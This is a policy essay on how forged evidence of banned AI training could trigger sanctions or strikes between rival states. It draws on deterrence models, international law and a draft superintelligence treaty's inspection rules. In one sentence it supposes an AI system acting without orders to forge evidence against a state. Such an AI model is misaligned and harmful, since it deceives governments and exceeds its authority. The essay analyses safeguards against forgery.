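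More precise evidence can also backfire when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. If an apparent attack comes from North Korean servers but lacks the code, it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to retaliate. In the paper's numerical example, this raises the chance of an attack from a quarter to a third.

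If the two rivals install instruments that usually record large training runs, a file with no matching record becomes less believable. An honest accusing state would then be harder to fool with a forgery, but a cheat who can avoid the instruments would also be safer.

Some improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. They include reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose authors the defender can identify.

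### Whom a false flag imitates

Baliga and colleagues also model an attacker that can disguise itself as another. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate attackers that are more aggressive, easier to imitate, easier to detect and easier to identify. Attackers that are easy to detect and identify make good disguises because the evidence usually points to them when they attack, so the defender readily believes evidence against them.

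In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, an operation run from China that had broken into government and commercial computers around the world. They suspected the Chinese government, but noted that another state might have operated from China to mislead them. China's reputation made it a plausible culprit, but also an attractive state to impersonate.

A forger in an AI dispute may need to frame one state for the prohibited training and someone else for the forgery. It chooses the accused state mainly because it wants that state to suffer, whatever the model predicts. The model applies more directly if the forger also plants clues about who wrote the file, and investigators should be careful with clues that point to a notorious forger with a recognisable style.

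### Committing to a response in advance

Once an attack has happened, it can no longer be deterred, so the defender weighs only the benefit of retaliating against the risk of a mistake. If the defender can commit to a response beforehand, it can also take deterrence into account. Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker then attacks less often or equally often.

The best policy can mean retaliating less after some signals. In one of their examples, the defender can receive no signal, an ambiguous signal or a strong one. Without a commitment, it retaliates after half of the ambiguous signals and half of the strong ones, and the attacker attacks whenever it can. With the best commitment, it never retaliates after an ambiguous signal and retaliates after three quarters of the strong ones. The attacker then attacks only when its gain is large, which halves the number of attacks. With fewer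 attacks, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, so ignoring it does less harm.

The paper recommends making such commitments through public declarations, treaties and standing military orders, and directing the threats at the attackers that are easiest to deter, who are not always the most aggressive. An ally that depends on the accusing state for its defence should be easier to deter from forgery than an AI system acting without orders.

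Having a milder punishment available can weaken deterrence in the model, because a defender that is unsure may use it instead of the stronger one that potential attackers feared. This counts against punishing a suspected forger lightly because the evidence is thin. It does not apply to reversible precautions, such as cutting off the suspect's access to intelligence files, since these are meant to prevent another forgery.

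### Where a forger differs from the model's attackers

The model fits the search for a forger fairly well, because several actors could have made the file, the evidence is unreliable, and the accusing state wants to punish only the guilty one. It fits the original accusation badly, because its attackers do not care whether the defender retaliates against somebody else, while a forger wants retaliation against the accused state. Baliga recognised this motive in a 2018 interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, saying that anyone who wanted to start a war between the United States and China would have "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it".

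This difference means that a quick response would help a forger, whereas in the model a defender that retaliates more readily deters every attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forger gains 10 if the accusing state punishes the accused state, loses 30 if the accusing state punishes the forger instead, and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If the accusing state acts on half of all such evidence files, forging one is worth 5 − 3, or 2, on average. If it acts on one in ten, because it waits for an inspection, forging one is worth 1 − 3, or −2. Waiting deters the forger even though the chance of catching it is the same. If the accusing state still acted on half of the files, it would have to raise the penalty above 50 to deter the forger.

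Patience also lets a state that really is cheating escape punishment if the evidence stays ambiguous. Patience is therefore a good policy only if something, such as an inspection, can make the evidence clearer.

Another difference is that the model gives attacker and defender separate roles. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if every player could both attack and defend, confusion about blame might sometimes prevent a conflict from spreading, because a victim that could not identify its attacker might not retaliate. That confusion would not help after a forged accusation, because the accused state knows who imposed the sanctions even if it does not know who forged the file. But the two rivals can compare their evidence before any retaliation, whereas the model does not allow suspects and defenders to talk first.

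### When a state answers for a forger

Even if investigators identify the forger, a government may not be legally responsible for the forgery. The main rules on this are articles that the International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001 and later published with a commentary. They are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals often rely on them.

Under *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. The articles do not list which acts are wrongful, so the accuser has to name a rule the forgery broke. This could be difficult if the forger's state never joined the AI training agreement. Lawyers might argue that the forgery broke the general rule against intervening in other states' affairs, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. The articles also set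 no standard of proof, so they do not settle how sure investigators need to be.

A state is responsible for what its officials do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their authority. This probably covers a faction in an intelligence service that used its position to forge a file.

Article 8 makes a state responsible for a private group's conduct if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States would have been responsible for the rebels' abuses only if it had "effective control" over the operations in which they were committed. An appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted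 "overall control", which means paying and equipping a group and helping to plan and supervise its military operations. The International Law Commission notes that the tribunal was dealing with individual crimes rather than state responsibility, and leaves the degree of control required to the facts of each case.

Under either test, a government that merely funded an exile group would probably not be responsible for a file that the group forged on its own initiative, but it would be if it had ordered the forgery. The case is harder when a government hires a private intelligence firm to look for evidence and the firm invents some. The commission says that a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally bear the risk that somebody will carry them out unlawfully. The accuser would therefore need the contract or a witness to show what the firm had agreed to do.

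A state can also become responsible for a private group's act afterwards, by adopting it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to continue it, which turned it into an act of the Iranian state. Verbal approval alone is usually not enough, so a government would not normally become responsible for someone else's forgery just by welcoming it.

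### Countermeasures and the risk of a mistake

A countermeasure is a step that would normally break a state's obligations to another state, but the law excuses it because the other state broke the law first. For example, if one party to an AI training agreement cheated, the other might suspend a promise to share technical data. A state may use countermeasures to make the offender comply or repair the damage, but not as punishment.

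Under the International Law Commission's articles, countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. They must not involve the threat or use of force, so a strike on a data centre could not be justified as a countermeasure. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before that. In a forgery case, these rules would give an innocent state a chance to answer.

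Lawyers use the term retorsion for unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation. Restricting chip exports is retorsion if no trade agreement forbids it. Many of the measures a government would probably try first may therefore need no legal excuse, even if the accusation turns out to be false.

The accusing state bears the risk of a mistake. *Countermeasures*, a compilation of the commission's commentary and later rulings, says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the other's wrongdoing proves unfounded. An accusing state that broke its obligations in response to a forged file would therefore have acted unlawfully, even if it sincerely believed the file was real.

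A 2008 arbitration shows how strict this can be. Mexico had imposed a tax that broke its obligations to foreign investors under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and defended it as a response to earlier American violations. The arbitrators rejected this defence because nobody had established those violations, and they had no power to rule on them because the United States was not a party to the case. They also held that a measure aimed at the United States could not remove the investors' own rights. A state that acted on forged evidence might likewise owe money to AI companies as well as to their government.

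### Withdrawing the accusation

If an accusing state has broken the law because of a forgery, it owes the accused state full reparation. It would have to resume meeting the obligations it suspended and compensate for financial damage. For an injury that cannot be measured in money, such as an insult to the state, the International Law Commission's articles provide for an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. These must be proportionate to the injury and must not humiliate the state that gives them.

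The articles are less clear about an accusation that led to no unlawful measures. A false statement may not break any obligation, and the accusing state may then owe nothing beyond what the agreement requires. Apologising would still be sensible, since the commission observes that a timely apology can do much to resolve a dispute. The accusing state could also offer to investigate how it came to believe the file and share the results. Both governments could describe themselves as victims of the same forger, which would make an apology less politically damaging for the accusing state's leaders at home.

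A state that made an accusation based on forged evidence should withdraw it without waiting for investigators to find the forger. The IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries in March 2003, but the White House did not admit until July that the uranium claim should have been left out of President Bush's speech to Congress.

Officials may hesitate to explain a withdrawal in detail because doing so could expose an informant or reveal access to a rival's computers. They can avoid much of this risk by explaining why the file is false without saying how they got it, as the IAEA did with the Niger documents. In an AI case, the accusing state could cite a wrong date, a satellite image that anyone can buy, or an inspector's finding that the chips at the named site were doing permitted work. If every useful reason is secret, experts whom both states trust could examine the evidence and announce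 only their conclusion.

The government's correction should name the site and the alleged run, say that the evidence was false, and list the measures that the government is lifting. A vaguer statement, such as "We no longer have confidence in this report", sounds like a diplomatic concession and leaves the accused state under suspicion. The correction should not say that the state has never broken the agreement, because exposing a forgery does not prove that. Officials should also send the correction to every government and agency that received the forged file, because later reports may still rely on that file.

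The accused state should hear privately before the announcement, so that it can prepare its public response and lift its own sanctions at the same time. It should also learn enough about the file to look for the forger, unless those details would expose a genuine informant.

A guilty state can also gain by claiming it was framed, because the claim may delay sanctions, send investigators looking for a forger who does not exist, and cast doubt on genuine evidence. The accusing state should therefore ask for an inspection before withdrawing anything.

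## Agreement rules that limit the damage

Two rivals can settle many of these questions before anyone forges a file by writing into their agreement who may accuse whom, what evidence counts and what happens next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest text on which to test such rules. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. No government has adopted the draft, which describes many of its numbers as guesses.

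The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anyone with a group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared site open to inspectors. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring.

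Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A forger would therefore only have to fake the size of a run, not its purpose. Without this presumption, however, an accuser would have to prove what the developers intended, and a real violator could claim to be building something harmless.

### Who may submit evidence

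Under the draft, almost anyone could submit evidence. Governments would pass on intelligence from their spies and satellites, and employees, suppliers, officials and researchers could report violations directly. The Technical Body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered.

This would help a forger, because one submission would reach both rivals, and analysts might trust it more coming through an international body. But the accused government would also see the charge, whereas Iran could not see much of the intelligence against it. The rule is more dangerous for genuine informants. The draft promises to protect their identities, but if an engineer reports a secret data centre in China, the Technical Body may be unable to give Beijing the whole report without revealing who wrote it.

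The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* is narrower. Only a state can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of another party to the agreement. The state must supply the information behind its suspicion, which puts its own reputation at risk. The same rule in an AI agreement would not keep forgeries out, since a forger could give a forged file to a state's intelligence service, but it would shut out informants who trust no government.

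A compromise would let anyone submit evidence but require a named state to adopt the charge before the Council acted on it. Under the draft, the Council could propose an inspection based on the Technical Body's own analysis, without any government having to answer for the evidence.

### Anonymous reports and rewards

The draft requires "optionally anonymous" reporting channels. A forger could freely use them as often as necessary, under several names. But a ban on anonymous reports would silence the people in most danger, such as staff on a secret government project. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the draft's first author, Scher, expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects.

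The agreement could treat an anonymous report as a reason to investigate, but never as proof. The reporting channel should also let investigators send questions back, because someone who works at a site can answer unexpected questions about it more easily than an outsider. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, which they can claim only by identifying themselves. Many genuine informants would presumably do so eventually and few forgers would, although a frightened informant might also stay anonymous.

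Scher also suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft leaves payment as an option, because critics might see it as bribing citizens to betray their countries. Payment would also attract people who forge for money, as whoever made the Niger papers may have done. If the agreement paid only after inspectors had found the chips, a forger who sent them to an empty building would earn nothing.

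### Secret intelligence

The draft relies on each government's own satellites, intercepts and spies, and forbids the parties to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. Its commentary suggests that the parties protect what they share by adopting the "third party rule" common among intelligence services, which bars anyone from passing on a report without the originating agency's permission. The rule would help a forger who had planted a file with a friendly service, because the accused state might never see the original. But without secret intelligence, the parties would have little chance of finding a hidden site.

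Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six ways of checking compliance, which they call layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They consider the six largely independent, so several would still work if a state defeated one. They also describe national intelligence as "harder for third parties to verify" than the others.

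The layers are less independent against a forger than against a cheat. One person could send a false tip, prepare a false witness for interview and plant a document with a spy, corrupting all three layers that depend on people. An agreement should count those three as one source until investigators show that they have separate origins. The technical layers would be much harder to fool together, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Sensors at declared sites also reveal little about an undeclared site, which is what a forger would probably invent.

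The chip records required by the draft would help an innocent state more. Each party would list its large groups of chips, with serial numbers where it had them, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A state accused of running a secret site could show where its chips were. But the draft estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, so a forger could claim that the hidden site used smuggled chips.

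### Who can order an inspection

In the draft, a challenge inspection would need "credible information" and the agreement of every Council member. The accused state would then have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Inspectors would come from a list both sides had approved, and no party would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

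As long as the Council consists of the United States and China, each can veto an inspection of itself. A forged file therefore could not force either state to open its data centres. But the veto would also protect a real violator, and an innocent state that used it would look guilty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does the opposite, and an inspection goes ahead unless the members vote to stop it.

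| | Draft AI agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain | 10 days |
| Who can stop an inspection | Any Council member | Three quarters of the Council, within 12 hours |
| Do the two disputing states vote? | Yes, if they sit on the Council | No |
| Who chooses the inspectors | Both sides approve them | The head of the inspecting organisation |
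| Notice to the inspected state | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Yearly limit | 20 in each state | None |
| Abuse of the right | No stated penalty | The Council reviews it and may charge the accuser the costs |

The convention's Council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Members may stop one only if they consider the request "frivolous, abusive" or clearly outside the treaty. A request based on a good forgery would not seem to be any of these to someone who had only half a day to read it, so the inspection would almost certainly go ahead. An innocent state should want it to. The state may still protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and if it does not want to give full access, it may offer other ways of proving its innocence.

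The AI agreement could not simply copy this voting rule, because if the Council had two members and excluded both sides of a dispute, nobody would be left to vote. The two powers could add neutral states to the Council, but they may not want others to decide who enters their data centres. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. A judge could demand to see the original file within hours, which a large council could not easily do. A forger would then have to deceive only one person, but the result would be a wasted visit rather than a sanction.

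Requiring both states to approve the inspectors seems worthwhile, because the accusing state's leaders would struggle to dismiss the result if a team they had accepted found nothing. The accused state could waste time by rejecting names, but the draft reduces that risk by having the list prepared in advance.

A real violator could use up the yearly limit of 20 visits by sending in false reports about its own empty warehouses and agreeing to inspections there. The Council can raise the limit, but only if every member agrees.

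### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

According to Scher, no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Governments may fear revealing what their spies know, receiving a demand in return, or looking foolish if inspectors find nothing.

In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. It calls the choice of one target questionable. Inspectors could have examined that site before the strike, although Syria might have obstructed them.

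Russia claimed that Britain had helped to stage the Douma attack. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. A false claim of forgery can evidently follow a real violation, and an early inspection that both sides had to accept would leave less room for such a claim.

If a state uses challenge inspections only for the most serious charges, demanding one becomes a hostile act. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided this by allowing each side up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason. Its inspectors visited only declared bases, so it is not a direct model for finding hidden sites. But if an AI agreement also allowed some visits without a stated reason, a government that received evidence it doubted could check the site named in it without accusing anyone. A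 forger would gain little from such a visit. The main drawback would be more foreign inspectors near commercial and military secrets.

### Evidence for an inspection and evidence for a penalty

Requiring two independent signs of cheating before sending inspectors may be less safe than it seems. In an example with invented numbers, a real violation produces a tip 20 per cent of the time and a suspicious satellite image 30 per cent of the time. A forger gets a false tip through 90 per cent of the time, and the innocent site it names looks suspicious on satellite images 10 per cent of the time. Inspectors who reach a site confirm a real violation 95 per cent of the time and wrongly report one at an innocent site 1 per cent of the time.

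| Rule | Real violations that lead to sanctions | Forgeries that lead to sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions after either sign, no inspection | 44% | 91% |
| Sanctions after both signs, no inspection | 6% | 9% |
| Inspection after either sign, sanctions only if inspectors confirm | 42% | 0.9% |

Requiring both signs stops most forgeries but misses nearly all real violations. Making inspections easy to trigger, then applying a strict test before imposing sanctions, stops more forgeries and catches more violations, but it leads to many wasted inspections. The advantage disappears if the accused state can veto the inspection.

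Inspections cannot disprove some charges. The draft also bans certain research, and Scher cites an estimate that developers made about half of the new techniques behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing. Satellites could not detect a cluster that small, and inspectors could not prove that nobody anywhere was using one. A forger who understood this would accuse a state of secret research rather than a secret data centre. An agreement could still allow interviews and searches after such a charge, but should require much stronger evidence before sanctions.

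### Penalties and the use of force

If the Council finds a violation, the draft lets it order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on AI hardware. None of the Council's penalties is automatic, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

But a state would not need the Council's approval for a Protective Action. Article XII of the draft lets any party act if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is training a prohibited model or "imminently intends" to. It defines neither "credible evidence" nor the "credible information" needed for an inspection, so the same forged file might meet both standards. The draft tells governments to try other measures first, except in an emergency. Its examples include sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN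 Security Council, but not inspection.

This combination is the draft's most serious weakness when one of the two powers accuses the other. The accused state can block the peaceful check, and the accusing state can order the attack alone. Other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, so an innocent state could be bound to accept a strike caused by someone else's forgery. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the state that attacked could veto the verdict.

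Deleting Article XII would not remove the danger, since governments could sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres without any agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that including this power in the agreement strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement limit it. Their limits include a ban on annexing territory, a duty to stop once the threat has gone, and a public statement naming the targets and the reason for attacking them. But a government may publish this statement after it attacks, and may delay it further for security reasons, so other states could not rely on it to catch a mistake in time.

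Three changes would make the article much less useful to a forger. A government would first have to demand an inspection of the named site, and could go further only if the accused state refused or inspectors confirmed the training run. A charge based only on banned research could never justify force. Evidence of intentions could never justify force either, because a forger can write a plan for a future data centre that inspectors cannot disprove. The drawback of this last change is that a government that waited for construction to begin would have less time to stop it.

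Automatic penalties would make a forgery more damaging. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came close to having them. If one participant complained of serious violations, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Automatic penalties deter cheating because a violator's allies cannot block them, but a forger would have to deceive only one government to trigger them. Negotiators who want automatic penalties could tie them to facts that inspectors have measured, such as undeclared chips at a site, and exclude documents as a trigger.

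An agreement might also penalise a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation from a refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal as a lesser breach of procedure. If states presumed a violation, a forger could incriminate its target by naming a building the target could not open, such as an intelligence headquarters. It seems better to treat the refusal as a lesser breach and give the state a chance to admit a neutral team or offer power records instead.

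A deceived government could also withdraw from the agreement. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so investigators would have longer to expose a forgery. But a withdrawing state would also have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Governments that believed a rival was cheating would rarely do that, and would be more likely to stay and cheat too.

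### Originals and a joint forensic team

The draft has no rule about preserving evidence. It could require every government to keep the original of any file it relied on and to record who had handled it. The government could also give the Technical Body the file's hash on the day the file arrived. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but would later prove that nobody had altered the file since that day.

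Sharing the original is harder, because it might identify an informant. Some organisations give each employee a slightly different copy of a document to trace leaks. The draft already lets staff examine sensitive training data on site, under supervision, without taking copies away. Experts from both states could examine a suspect file in the same way, at a neutral place. If the accusing government refused to show the file even to them, it could still ask for an inspection but could not use the file to justify sanctions.

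The two states could appoint a joint forensic team before any dispute, so that they would not have to argue over its members during a crisis. The team would test whether the file was genuine, and a slower inquiry would search for its maker under the stricter standards that attribution needs. Experts from a guilty state would probably call every file a forgery, and experts from the accusing state might defend a forged one. A split opinion should therefore never delay an inspection.

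### Making forgery an offence

The draft protects whistleblowers who report "in good faith" but sets no penalty for those who don't. Each party could make it a crime to knowingly submit false evidence to the Technical Body. American law punishes company executives who knowingly certify false financial reports. Scher cites it as a model for AI companies' declarations, and the same idea could apply to accusers. If an official had to sign a statement about where a file came from, a faction that forged evidence would need someone willing to risk prison to sign it.

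A foreign intelligence officer would have little to fear from such a law, since no government would hand over its own agent. The law would be more useful against middlemen, private intelligence firms and insiders, whom a court can reach.

Making forgery a crime could frighten genuine informants, because a guilty state would be quick to charge a whistleblower with it. The agreement should therefore forbid the accused state to prosecute anyone over a report against it. Another country could try the case, but only after the joint team had found that the file was false and that the suspect knew it. Submitting a false file by honest mistake would have to stay legal.

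The law would need one more exception, for police stings. Scher suggests that police might pose as recruiters for a secret AI project to catch researchers willing to join one. A rival's spies could mistake the sting for a real project. The police could tell the Technical Body in confidence beforehand, although a leak would ruin the operation.

### The time a real violator would gain

One objection is that each of these safeguards also helps a state that cheats. A guilty state can demand the original, dispute the forensic report, reject inspectors and call the charge a forgery, while its chips keep running.

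How much this matters depends on the size of the hidden site. Under the draft, the accused state has five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors. The table shows what a violator could do in those six days, based on the draft's estimate of chip speed. Nobody knows how far above the legal limit a dangerous system would need to go, so the last column uses 1,000 times the limit as an illustration.

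| H100 chips at the site | Time to reach the legal limit | Computing done in six days | Time for a run 1,000 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 52 times the limit | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 5 times the limit | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Half the limit | 32 years |

Six days is plenty of time to break the law but, on this assumption, only about 5 per cent of the time the largest site would need to build something dangerous. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips or more, but would find it very hard to locate those with fewer than 100. The sites that could do the most damage in a week are therefore the easiest for a government to check from outside.

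These figures may be too reassuring. A state could link many small sites into one training run. According to the draft, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. If existing AI systems could do most AI research on their own, a violator might make progress without any large training run. A pause would also be harmful if the accusation arrived in the last week of a real run, although a forger would also choose to describe a run in its last week.

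The agreement can reduce the time that a cheating state gains. The explanation, the forensic tests and the inspection can all begin on the first day and share a single deadline, so that disputing one does not delay the others. Meanwhile, the accusing state can take reversible steps, such as suspending chip exports. The draft's rule allowing officials to watch the site and search departing vehicles could take effect when the accusing state makes its request, before the Council decides. A guilty state could still hide the evidence, but only by stopping the prohibited run.

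A pause before irreversible measures is hardest to defend when the accused state refuses all access, because waiting longer will not produce better evidence. In that case the pause should end early. An innocent state would know this in advance, so it would have a strong reason to allow some access.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so a required pause would not hold back a government that is certain it faces disaster. It would have more effect on a government whose officials disagreed about the file, because the doubters could cite the rule and ask for an inspection first.
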